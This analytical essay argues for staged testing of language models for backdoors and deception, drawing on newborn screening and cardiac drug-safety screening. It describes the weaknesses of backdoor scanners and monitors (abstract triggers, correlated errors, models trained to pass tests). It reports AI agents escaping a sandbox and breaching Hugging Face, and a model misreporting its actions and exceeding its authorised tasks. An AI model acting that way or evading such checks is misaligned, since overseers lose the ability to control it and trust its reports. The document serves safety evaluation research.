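1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function, f, that answers 0 or 1 to each input.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution to be the trigger.
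3. The attacker makes a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a small share, ε, of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger in the second step makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender could not tell which of the two functions was the original. Real attackers can usually choose their triggers, so the game is easier for the defender than a real attack would be.

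Suppose first that the defender has unlimited computing power. The result then depends on how flexible the functions are, as measured by their VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. The defender's chance of being wrong is roughly proportional to d × ε, so defence works well when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defender takes a small sample of the function's answers, uses them to predict the answer to the suspicious input, and repeats this with new samples. If most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer, the defender flags the input. Although rarity helps the attacker in ordinary testing, it makes a backdoor easier to defend against with this method, because the samples are less likely to contain altered answers.

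When computing power is limited, whether a defence exists depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class from examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, the defence can be as fast as running the tree once if all inputs are equally likely. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the much broader class of all circuits of reasonable size. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for neural networks. It is unknown whether the models developers actually train are easier to defend.

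Like Anthropic's defection probes, a successful defence of this kind would protect a system in use, but it would not show before release that the system was safe.

### Searching a model's internals for deception

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a model. Some argue that this is the most realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model can easily control what it writes but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Neel Nanda, who did much to popularise the field, used to agree, but in May 2025 he argued that interpretability is unlikely to find deception reliably either.

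One reason is that the tools for inspecting a model's internals are inexact. Models appear to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap. Sparse autoencoders are used to separate them but reproduce the activations only approximately. The part they leave out might be noise or what the tester is looking for.

Researchers also have no reliable answer to check interpretability tools against. A radiologist can compare a scan with a biopsy, but nobody has a complete and correct account of what a language model is computing. When researchers plant a backdoor in a model, they know what a tool should find, but they have no such answer for flaws they didn't plant.

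Proving that something is absent is also very hard. A tester who understands 99% of a model can't rule out deception in the other 1%. The probes on the Gaperon models missed a signal, and the researchers knew this only because they had the trigger.

Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he is thinking mainly of systems far more intelligent than people. He is not very confident in his prediction, because a breakthrough could change what the tools can do, especially if AI systems carry out much of the research.

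He still recommends interpretability, as part of a portfolio of imperfect methods. Behavioural tests can't meet that standard either, and he thinks it is unfair to reject them for this while assuming that interpretability will do better. Testers could read a model's written reasoning, or insert the conclusion that it is not being tested, as if the model had written it. They could also question several copies separately and look for inconsistencies, or set traps to expose the model's intentions. Interpretability tools would add further evidence, and they might fail in different cases from the behavioural tests.

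How much additional testing methods help depends on how much their errors differ. Knight and Leveson's programs were written by separate programmers and still failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, so testers would have to measure the overlap between methods instead of assuming it is small.

### TrojAI's verdict on language models

In TrojAI's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They cite abstract triggers and the number of possible text inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, for example, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. Testing a billion of them every second would take more than 300 million years.

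They also found that a detection method that works for one kind of AI, such as image recognition, often fails for another. After removing a trojan, a defender still can't be certain that the model is clean. They recommend combining several safeguards, including careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, input filters and continuous monitoring.

The claim that traditional detection methods are obsolete for language models seems too strong when the trigger is fixed. Poisoned models often give clues about the trigger, so a tester often doesn't have to try every string. Two teams had perfect scores in TrojAI's own language-model round, and Microsoft's scanner later detected most of the backdoored models in its tests without flagging any clean ones.

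These results don't refute the conclusion about abstract triggers, because the models were fairly small and most had a fixed trigger with a fixed reply. So if Microsoft's scanner finds nothing in a model of similar size, that is fairly good evidence that the model has no short, fixed trigger, but very little evidence that it has no abstract one.

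## The case for weak tests as the first of several stages

A scanner can help a tester decide which models to examine more closely, even though a model that passes the scan may still be unsafe. Doctors use weak tests this way in population screening, where they test large numbers of apparently healthy people for a disease that few of them have. The small group who test positive then get a slower and more expensive test to diagnose the disease, and doctors treat only those who have it.

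The case for staged testing of AI is that an early test could be useful even if it only flagged most of the bad models without flagging too many good ones. Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic is no objection to such a test, because nobody would use the test to certify a model.

### How newborn screening works

A few days after a baby is born, a nurse or midwife pricks the baby's heel and collects a few drops of blood on a paper card. A laboratory tests the dried blood with a tandem mass spectrometer, which measures many substances at once. Abnormal levels can be a sign of an inherited disease such as methylmalonic aciduria, in which the body can't fully break down parts of some proteins and fats, so a harmful acid builds up. A special diet, sometimes with vitamin B12, can prevent some of the damage if it starts early.

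*Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* reports the results of one national programme up to July 2019. The laboratory found 311 babies with one of the diseases it screened for, or about 1 in 3,200. The screening had a sensitivity of 98.7% and missed about four affected babies. It wrongly flagged 0.035% of the healthy babies, or about 350, so 47% of the flagged babies had a disease. That share later rose to 58% as the laboratory improved its statistical tools and added more second tests.

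Most programmes have many more false alarms. A review, *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, reports that the first test has a sensitivity of 99.1% but that only 12.8% of the babies it flags have a disease. Many laboratories therefore run a second test on flagged samples, often before they contact the family. *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening* explains that this test is too slow and expensive to run on every baby, but is more specific and uses a different method. A different method helps because an abnormal first result can have a harmless cause, such as a temporary condition, and repeating the same measurement might repeat the mistake.

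Hu, Yang and colleagues describe both stages at a centre in Zhejiang, China, in an abstract in *Screening Pathways through China, the Asia Pacific Region, the World*. The centre screened 145,444 babies in 2017, and the first test flagged 239 for two related diseases. The second test narrowed these to 15, of whom 8 had one of the diseases. Without the second test, the centre would have had to follow up 239 families to find those 8 babies.

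A first stage can be useful even if nearly everyone it flags is healthy. *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* reports that a Minnesota laboratory screened 142,517 babies in 2012 and 2013 and ran a second test on the 1,618 who were flagged. Only 4 of those, or about 1 in 400, had a disease. But because of the first test, 99% of the babies screened did not need the expensive second one.

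### Wilson and Jungner's criteria

*Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, written by Wilson and Jungner for the World Health Organization in 1968, gives governments ten criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease. Having a good test is only one of them, and several of the others are relevant to AI.

The disease should have a recognisable latent or early stage. A backdoor meets this criterion well, because it is in the model's weights before anyone triggers it. There should also be an accepted treatment. AI does badly on this criterion, since Reese and colleagues describe removing a trojan without damaging the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. But a developer can always decide not to release a model, so a test that flags the model can prevent harm even if nobody knows how to repair the flaw.

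Wilson and Jungner also require an adequate understanding of how the disease develops from its latent stage. Doctors know roughly what happens to a baby with untreated methylmalonic aciduria, but nobody knows how often an odd pattern in a half-trained model leads to dangerous behaviour in the finished one. A developer therefore can't easily tell which early signs justify stopping.

Another criterion is an agreed policy on whom to treat. For a developer, this means deciding before the test what score will stop a release, because developers may be tempted to explain away a bad result when a launch is near. Finally, screening should be a continuing process. Unlike a baby's genes, a model's weights change with every further round of training, so a developer would have to repeat the test.

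### What a flag means when the flaw is rare

Suppose a public repository contains 100,000 language models, and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. A tester runs a scanner with a sensitivity of 88%, about the same as Microsoft's scanner had on models with fixed replies. Suppose also that its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags, is 1%.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
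| Backdoored | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models have a backdoor, so about 8% of flags are correct. Among the cleared models, about 1 in 8,200 has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the test.

The same result follows from a short formula:

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate).

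Before the test, the odds that a model has a backdoor are 1 to 999. A flag from the scanner multiplies those odds by 0.88/0.01, or 88, which gives 88 to 999, a probability of about 8%. Because this multiplier is fixed, the chance that a flag is right depends heavily on the base rate. That chance is 91% if 1 model in 10 has a backdoor and less than 0.1% if 1 in 100,000 does. Nobody knows the true base rate for models from ordinary training.

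A screening test whose flags are right only 8% of the time is acceptable if the tester can thoroughly examine all 1,087 flagged models. But screening lets more backdoored models through than examining every model would. Suppose a thorough examination finds 90% of backdoors. Examining all 100,000 models would let 10 backdoored ones through, while examining only the flagged models would let through about 21, made up of the 12 that the scanner missed and about 9 that the examination missed.

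So screening cuts the number of examinations by 99% but doubles the number of missed backdoors. That tradeoff makes sense for a repository with too many models to examine them all, but not for a company that trains a few large models a year and can examine each one thoroughly. Such a company has more use for screening where it has a very large number of cases, such as the individual actions its models take.

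The false-positive rate is also hard to establish. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but at 95% confidence that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 21%. At that rate, the scanner would flag about 20,600 clean models in the repository along with the 88 backdoored ones, so only about 0.4% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

The researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 8,600 to show that it is as low as Sweden's 0.035%. The Swedish laboratory could measure such a low rate because it had tested a million babies.

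### When two tests make the same mistakes

The tester can run a second test on the 1,087 flagged models. Suppose it has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate as the scanner, and its errors are independent of the scanner's. It will flag about 77 of the 88 backdoored models and 10 of the 999 clean ones. Together, the two fairly weak tests raise the probability that a model they both flag has a backdoor from 0.1% to nearly 89%.

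Adding the second test also raises the number of backdoored models that get through, from 12 of the 100 with the scanner alone to 23. The tester can offset some of this increase by lowering the scanner's threshold, but the second test then has more false alarms to remove.

The improvement depends heavily on the second test's false alarms being independent of the scanner's. The scanner came close to flagging one clean model because a harmless phrase made the model's answers unusually similar. A second test that also looks for similar answers could easily be misled in the same way. The table shows how the improvement changes as the second test repeats more of the scanner's false alarms.

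| Share of false alarms repeated | Clean models flagged twice | Chance that a twice-flagged model has a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 10 | 89% |
| 5% | 50 | 61% |
| 10% | 100 | 44% |
| 50% | 500 | 13% |

In every row, the second test could still have a false-positive rate of 1% across all clean models, so a tester who measures the two tests separately can't tell which row applies. They would have to run both tests on the same clean models, and they would need many, since the scanner would raise only about 10 false alarms on 1,000 clean models.

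Tests can also miss the same backdoors. Two tests that both depend on memorised text, for example, will tend to miss the same abstract triggers. Suppose the tester runs both tests on every model and trusts only those that pass both. Between 1 and 2 of the 100 backdoored models will pass if the misses are independent, but about 10 will if the second test misses 80% of the backdoors that the scanner misses.

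Laboratories reduce this problem by measuring something different the second time. In Zhejiang, the first test measured propionylcarnitine, and the second measured methylmalonic acid and two other substances. Similarly, a tester can try a scanner's candidate trigger on the model and read the answers. If the scanner's scoring formula wrongly flagged a harmless phrase, someone who reads the answers is much less likely to make the same mistake.

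### Staged monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's monitoring closely parallels newborn screening. The company expanded this monitoring after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token it produces. If they detect something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. Serious cases go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

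The first stage is a mechanistic test, which has to use little compute because it runs on every token. It doesn't have to be accurate enough to justify stopping a training run, because later stages can remove its false alarms.

OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack to see whether the new system would have detected it. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (the sealed-off environment meant to contain them) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew about this attack when it expanded the system, so the replay is weak evidence that it would detect new kinds of attack.

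A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The model was already out by then, so monitoring limited the incident but didn't prevent it.

### Decisions about training and release

AI developers also decide in stages whether a model should go further. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a certification body or a dedicated "red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) test models before they go into critical systems. They advise combining this testing with other safeguards.

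OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's progress into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. Early on, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring than on the model behaving well.

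OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a narrow test of the GPT-6 Astra model that used "honeypots", tempting targets set up to see whether a model will attack them. Researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched for attempts to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. By the rule of three, a clean record over 100 such tests would still allow a rate of up to 3%. As further safeguards, OpenAI planned to monitor Astra after release and to give only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities at first.

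On 28 September 2026, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledged that safety cases for AI can't yet be as rigorous as those in these industries, and called them an "aspirational north star".

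According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines call for developers to monitor with high sensitivity and automatically pause a run before a serious alert leads to harm. Developers should also track evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, and set the levels at which it would block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

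OpenAI also proposed ways to stop a team from approving its own work too easily. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by Bu Shuqing on a Chinese financial news site, describes a rule that someone who didn't help make the team's main argument must write a dissenting report looking for flaws in the safety case. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

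On the same day, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

This shows that a test result can stop a release, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence for early narrow tests, because the model was being considered for release within weeks and misbehaved often enough for ordinary behavioural tests to reveal it. A model that misbehaved only in response to a rare trigger might have passed.

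OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. That is the closest thing to treatment in this case, and it is risky if the company trains against its own tests. In the *Sleeper Agents* study, adversarial training taught models to pass the researchers' tests while the backdoor remained. If a later model passes, the result will be more convincing if the tests were not used in training.

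### The problem of false confidence

Critics of weak tests can accept this arithmetic and still object that people will misuse the results. A developer whose model passes may cut back on later testing, especially if a competitor is about to release something. If the developer would otherwise have examined every model thoroughly, adding a weak test could make things worse, as it did when the tester examined only the flagged models in the repository.

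A 2026 incident at OpenAI supports part of this objection. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on difficult problems for long periods. After OpenAI gave a limited number of employees access, the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new evaluations and monitoring, and later restored limited access.

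Defenders of staged testing can reply that this is how stages are supposed to work. The evaluations missed the failures, but limited internal use exposed them before public release. The harm comes from letting a pass replace a later stage, and a developer can prevent that by deciding in advance that a pass only qualifies a model for the next test. Newborn screening has the same limitation. The Swedish programme missed about four cases, so a doctor shouldn't rule out metabolic disease in a sick child just because the heel-prick test was clear.

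This is a good reply as long as the developer keeps to the rule, but a company can usually change its own rules. Outside assessors might make that harder. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions.

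Competition is another reason to doubt that a company will keep to its rule. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI proposed on 30 November that developers across the industry should show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind.

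Even if every developer kept to such a rule, stages would help only with failures that could occur in at least one stage. Limited internal use exposed the long-running model's failures because they occurred during ordinary work. Hilton's imaginary model, which changes its behaviour when its input contains signs that the year is 2032, would behave well in the sandbox, with employees and with the first users, because none of those stages would contain the trigger.

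## How drug developers screen for a rare fatal heart rhythm

Staged testing can still help with a failure too rare to occur at any stage, if the tester can measure an earlier step in the process that causes it. Drug developers do this for torsades de pointes, a fast, abnormal heart rhythm that can cause sudden death. Clinical trials seldom include enough patients for it to appear, so developers start with a laboratory test on cells that measures one step leading to it. This is probably the closest working parallel to an early mechanistic test of an AI model, and researchers have had decades to find out how well it works.

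### From a blocked channel to a dangerous rhythm

At each heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's muscle cells contract. The cells then have to reset, which they do largely by letting potassium flow out through channels in their membranes. One of the most important is the hERG channel, which takes its name from the human ether-à-go-go-related gene. A drug can cause torsades in three steps:

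1. The drug blocks some of the hERG channels, so less potassium flows out.
2. The cells take longer to reset. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, this lengthens the QT interval, the time that the heart's main pumping chambers take to activate and reset. Doctors correct the interval for heart rate, because it is naturally shorter when the heart beats faster.
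3. Some cells fire again before they have finished resetting, which can set off torsades. The rhythm may stop by itself, or it may turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping.

Most people who take a hERG-blocking drug never develop torsades. Vargas, Rolf and other drug-industry scientists explain in *Time for a Fully Integrated Nonclinical–Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) that torsades requires enough of the drug in the heart, a blocked hERG channel and a susceptible patient at the same time. A second medicine can contribute. For example, the antihistamine terfenadine could reach dangerous concentrations in people who also took a medicine that stopped their bodies from breaking terfenadine down.

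Between 1988 and 2001, companies withdrew ten drugs from the world market because of sudden deaths attributed to torsades. The drugs had different medical uses, but researchers later found that all of them blocked the hERG channel. Laboratories could therefore use a narrow test, checking a new drug for hERG block without waiting for a patient to develop torsades.

In 2005, the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, adopted two guidelines. S7B, *The Non-Clinical Evaluation of the Potential for Delayed Ventricular Repolarization*, covers laboratory and animal tests, and E14 covers studies in people. Both rely on the QT interval as a surrogate marker, a measurable sign used in place of the harm.

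### Five stages of testing

A new drug typically goes through five stages:

1. In the hERG assay, a laboratory uses cells that produce human hERG channels. A machine controls the voltage across each cell's membrane and measures the current as the concentration of the drug rises. The main result is the IC₅₀, the concentration that blocks half of the current.
2. In the animal study, researchers give the drug to dogs or monkeys and measure the QT interval. This can reveal effects that the hERG assay misses, such as those of substances the body makes from the drug.
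3. In a "thorough QT" study, people take the drug, often at more than the normal dose. They also take a placebo and usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens the QT interval. If the researchers can't detect moxifloxacin's effect, they can't trust a clean result for the new drug. The drug passes if they can rule out a lengthening of 10 milliseconds or more.
4. In larger trials, doctors watch patients for abnormal heart rhythms and related problems.
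5. After approval, doctors report suspected cases, and regulators can add a warning or have the drug withdrawn.

Only the last two stages are likely to involve torsades itself, and usually only the last has enough patients to reveal it. CredibleMeds, a public database, lists 62 of 1,714 approved drugs as known causes of torsades.

Companies often run the hERG assay long before they have a finished drug. According to *Value of non-clinical cardiac repolarization assays* (Valentin, Pollard and colleagues, 2010), early results help chemists learn how a molecule's structure relates to the hazard and design a safer molecule. A developer whose language model fails an early test usually has no equally reliable way to redesign the model.

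The human study is far more expensive. Vargas and colleagues say companies have spent more than $1 billion on over 450 thorough QT studies, or about $2 million each.

### The safety margin

A strong hERG blocker can be harmless if very little of it reaches the heart, and a weak one can be dangerous at a high concentration. Developers therefore compare the concentration that blocks the channel with the concentration in patients:

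safety margin = IC₅₀ / highest concentration of free drug in the blood.

Free drug is the part that has not attached itself to proteins in the blood. In the simplest model of how a drug binds to the channel, the share of the current it blocks in a patient is

1 / (1 + safety margin).

At a margin of 1, the drug blocks half of the current. At 30 it blocks about 3%, and at 300 about 0.3%.

A laboratory can decide what margin is large enough by testing drugs whose effects on people are already known. ICH's *E14/S7B Questions and Answers* (2022), a set of training slides, gives the example of an imaginary drug with an IC₅₀ of 30,000 nanograms per millilitre and a highest free concentration of about 288, which makes its margin 104. The laboratory runs the same assay on three reference drugs and divides each IC₅₀ by the concentration that lengthens the QT interval by 10 milliseconds in people.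 This gives margins of 23 for moxifloxacin, 10 for ondansetron and 44 for dofetilide. The pooled estimate is 22, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 51. The laboratory uses 51, the top of that range, as its threshold, so the imaginary drug's margin of 104 counts as low risk.

Dividing the blocking concentration by exposure puts very different drugs on roughly the same scale. Dofetilide blocks the channel at a concentration thousands of times lower than moxifloxacin does, but their margins differ only by a factor of two.

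The laboratory needs to test the reference drugs the same way as the new one because the IC₅₀ depends on the test method. Ridder, Leishman and colleagues (2020), in *A systematic strategy for estimating hERG block potency*, simulated the assay with three voltage patterns. Terfenadine's IC₅₀ was 54 nanomoles per litre with a pattern that imitated a slow heartbeat, but 394 with a simpler pattern repeated about twice a minute. A laboratory that measured a margin of 30 with the simpler pattern would get only about 4 with the heartbeat pattern.

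### Drugs that passed the early tests

*Can non‐clinical repolarization assays predict the results of clinical thorough QT studies?* (Park, Gintant and colleagues, 2018) compared early tests with human QT studies for 150 drugs that companies had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration. Of these drugs, 43 lengthened the QT interval in people.

The table shows their results as reported in *The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* (Valentin, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022). The exposure multiple is how far above the human concentration the researchers looked for an effect. At a multiple of 30, for example, a drug fails the hERG assay if its safety margin is below 30.

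| Exposure multiple | hERG sensitivity | hERG specificity | Animal sensitivity | Animal specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 89% | 18% | 100% |
| 10 | 33% | 91% | 15% | 100% |
| 30 | 50% | 92% | 57% | 91% |

Both tests gave few false alarms but missed many drugs, especially at low multiples. The figures are approximate because each row covers a different set of 30 to 74 drugs. This is also why the animal test's sensitivity could fall slightly between multiples of 3 and 10.

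Of the 150 drugs, 43 lengthened the QT interval. At least one early test, at up to 30 times the human concentration, had shown a warning sign for 15 of those 43, but not for the other 28. Only 8 of the 107 drugs that didn't lengthen the interval had shown one. A warning sign was much more informative than a clean result, since 65% of the 23 drugs with a warning sign lengthened the interval and 22% of the 127 without one did, compared with 29% of all 150.

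The early tests did better on drugs with larger effects. The table combines Vargas and colleagues' count of all 43 drugs with Valentin and colleagues' count of those the tests missed.

| QT lengthening in people | Drugs | Missed by the early tests |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 milliseconds | 17 | 14 |
| 10 to 20 milliseconds | 19 | 11 |
| More than 20 milliseconds | 7 | 3 |

Half of the drugs that the early tests missed had small effects, which are less worrying. But the tests also missed three of the seven drugs with the largest effects.

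Missing or poor data caused some of these misses. Park and colleagues studied three kinds of early test, the third on animal heart tissue, but only 9 of the 28 drugs had results from all three. For one drug, the FDA had only a hERG result at a single concentration, measured with an unusual amount of potassium in the solution. The company later supplied more data, which showed that the tissue test had been positive.

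Other drugs may act in ways that the hERG assay is too narrow to detect, even if the laboratory runs it perfectly. For example, a drug can stop cells from delivering new hERG channels to their surface, or the body can turn the drug into another substance that blocks the channel. A drug can also affect other channels or change the heart rate.

Strauss, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Translational Models and Tools to Reduce Clinical Trials* that the FDA's records of human QT studies don't include drugs that companies had already dropped because of hERG or animal results. If companies drop most of the strong hERG blockers, the dangerous drugs that remain will tend to be those that the assay misses. Because of this selection effect, Park and colleagues' figures may underestimate the assay's sensitivity among all the drugs that companies consider. The same could happen with a test for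 backdoors if developers discarded the models it flagged before anyone measured its sensitivity.

The 2025 paper *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* argues that the 65% miss rate calls the S7B strategy into question. It also notes that this rate conflicts with an earlier review of published studies, in which 91% of drugs that lengthened the QT interval in people also did so in animals. However, that review accepted results as reported and set no limit on the exposure multiple, so some animals may have received far more of the drug than patients would.

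### Why other studies find too many false alarms

Other researchers describe the hERG assay as sensitive but not very specific, which is almost the opposite of what Park and colleagues found. The findings differ partly because the two groups use different thresholds and partly because they try to predict different outcomes.

Ridder and colleagues wanted to predict torsades itself. They worked within the Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an initiative to develop better tests for torsades risk. A CiPA team had classified 28 well-known drugs by risk: 8 high, 11 intermediate and 9 low. Several laboratories then tested unlabelled samples of all 28 with the same voltage pattern.

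| Safety margin required | High- and intermediate-risk drugs missed | Low-risk drugs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27% | 33% |
| 300 | 2% | 67% |

At a threshold of 300, the assay misses almost no risky drugs but flags two-thirds of the low-risk ones. A researcher who looks only at low exposure multiples will instead find it highly specific but insensitive.

The threshold can't fully explain the difference, because the results also differ at a threshold of 30. Ridder and colleagues found a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 67% there, while Park and colleagues found 50% and 92%. Park and colleagues could count a drug as positive if it lengthened the QT interval by only about 5 milliseconds. Effects that small can have many causes besides hERG block, and counting them as positive lowers the assay's sensitivity.

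What counts as a false alarm also depends on which outcome the test is meant to predict. Ranolazine, a heart drug, blocks the hERG channel and lengthens the QT interval, but it rarely if ever causes torsades. Flagging it is therefore a false alarm if the test is meant to predict torsades, but not if it is meant to predict a longer QT interval.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results in Wallis's *Integrated risk assessment and predictive value to humans of non-clinical repolarization assays* (2009). According to Valentin and colleagues' tables, Wallis found a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of 14% at an exposure multiple of 30. Like Park and colleagues, Wallis compared the assay with human QT studies. But Wallis had fewer than 20 drugs, so a few unusual ones could have changed the figures substantially.

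Ridder and colleagues recommend different thresholds at different stages. Early on, a company can use a lower threshold, such as 30, to shorten a long list of candidates. Some dangerous drugs will get through, but later tests may catch them. Near the end, a higher one, such as 300, is better for deciding which drugs need no further investigation of hERG block. A margin above 300 divides the odds that a drug is dangerous by 16.5, while a margin above 30 divides them by only 2.5.

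### Verapamil and tests of several channels

Verapamil, a drug for high blood pressure and some heart conditions, is a well-known false positive in the hERG assay. In Ridder and colleagues' data, it blocked half of the hERG current at 452 nanomoles per litre. Quinidine, one of the high-risk drugs, needed more than twice that concentration. Yet verapamil is in the low-risk group, and a company that relied only on the hERG assay might have rejected it.

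Verapamil is safer than its hERG result suggests because it also blocks calcium channels. Potassium flowing out of a heart cell helps the cell reset, while calcium flowing in delays the reset. Verapamil reduces both flows, and the two effects largely cancel out.

Raising or lowering the hERG threshold can't separate verapamil from a dangerous drug with the same safety margin. CiPA's developers therefore proposed measuring a drug's effect on several ion channels and entering the results into a computer model of a human heart cell. They would then check the model's predictions on heart cells grown from human stem cells. Ridder and colleagues report that the computer model classified drugs better than the hERG safety margin did at either threshold.

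This improvement depended on knowing how the channels work together. A tester who finds a suspicious feature inside a language model usually doesn't know what else in the model might cancel its effect.

False alarms like verapamil can also be hard to discover. Vargas and colleagues say that hERG and QT results may have stopped companies from developing safe and effective drugs. But a company that drops a drug after an early test never finds out whether the drug would have harmed anyone, so no one knows how many safe and effective drugs have been lost this way.

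### What two clean results add

Vargas and colleagues define a drug as "double-negative" if it has a safety margin of at least 30 in the hERG assay and doesn't lengthen the QT interval in an animal study at 10 times the human concentration. They argue that torsades is so unlikely with these drugs that many of them shouldn't need a detailed QT study in people.

Strauss and colleagues at the FDA show how the argument depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 10% of drugs could cause torsades. If a clean result on each test multiplies the odds by 0.3, two clean results reduce the probability that a drug could cause torsades to about 1%. If each multiplies the odds by 0.1, the probability falls to about 0.1%.

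They agree that double-negative drugs are probably low risk but don't accept the industry group's exact figures. Vargas and colleagues averaged results from studies of 12 to 367 drugs and gave small studies as much weight as large ones. Journals may also have been more likely to publish some results than others.

Park and colleagues' figures are much less encouraging, at least for predicting a longer QT interval. If 20% of drugs lengthen the interval, two clean results by Vargas and colleagues' definition would lower the probability that a drug does so only to about 10%, and even then only if the two tests make independent mistakes. Strauss and colleagues expect the tests to improve as laboratories adopt the more detailed standards that ICH was then drafting.

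Under the guidance that ICH approved in 2022, double-negative results can support human evidence but not replace it, which is a smaller role than the industry group wanted. This support is especially useful for cancer drugs, which are often too toxic to give to healthy volunteers at high doses. *FDA's insights*, a 2025 article on QT testing, explains that a company with limited human data can normally conclude only that an average QT lengthening of 20 milliseconds or more is unlikely. If its human ECG results are good and sufficiently sensitive tests give a double-negative result, it can conclude that the drug has a low risk of causing dangerous rhythms by delaying the heart's reset.

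Vargas and colleagues report that since the 2005 guidelines, no new drug has left the market because of unexpected QT lengthening. This success is not due to the hERG assay alone. In Park and colleagues' data, the human study identified 28 drugs that had shown no warning sign in the early tests. An AI developer who copied only the cheap first stage should not expect similar results.

### Liver injury and Hy's law

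Drug developers have no equivalent of the hERG assay for severe liver injury, because drugs that cause it don't share a single known mechanism. FDA's 2009 guidance for companies, *Drug-Induced Liver Injury*, defines severe injury as irreversible liver failure that kills the patient or requires a transplant. Most drugs that cause it do so in only a few patients, so a trial can easily miss it.

But trials can reveal milder cases. Hyman Zimmerman, a liver specialist, observed that at least 10% of patients die if a drug damages their liver cells and also causes jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes. This is known as Hy's law.

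Doctors look for these cases with two kinds of blood test. The first measures enzymes such as ALT, which leak from damaged liver cells. Raised ALT is fairly common and often harmless. The second measures bilirubin, a yellow waste product that the liver removes from the blood. The liver has a lot of spare capacity, so if cell damage makes bilirubin build up, the damage is already extensive. A typical Hy's law case has ALT at least three times the upper limit of normal and bilirubin more than twice its upper limit, with no blocked bile duct or other explanation.

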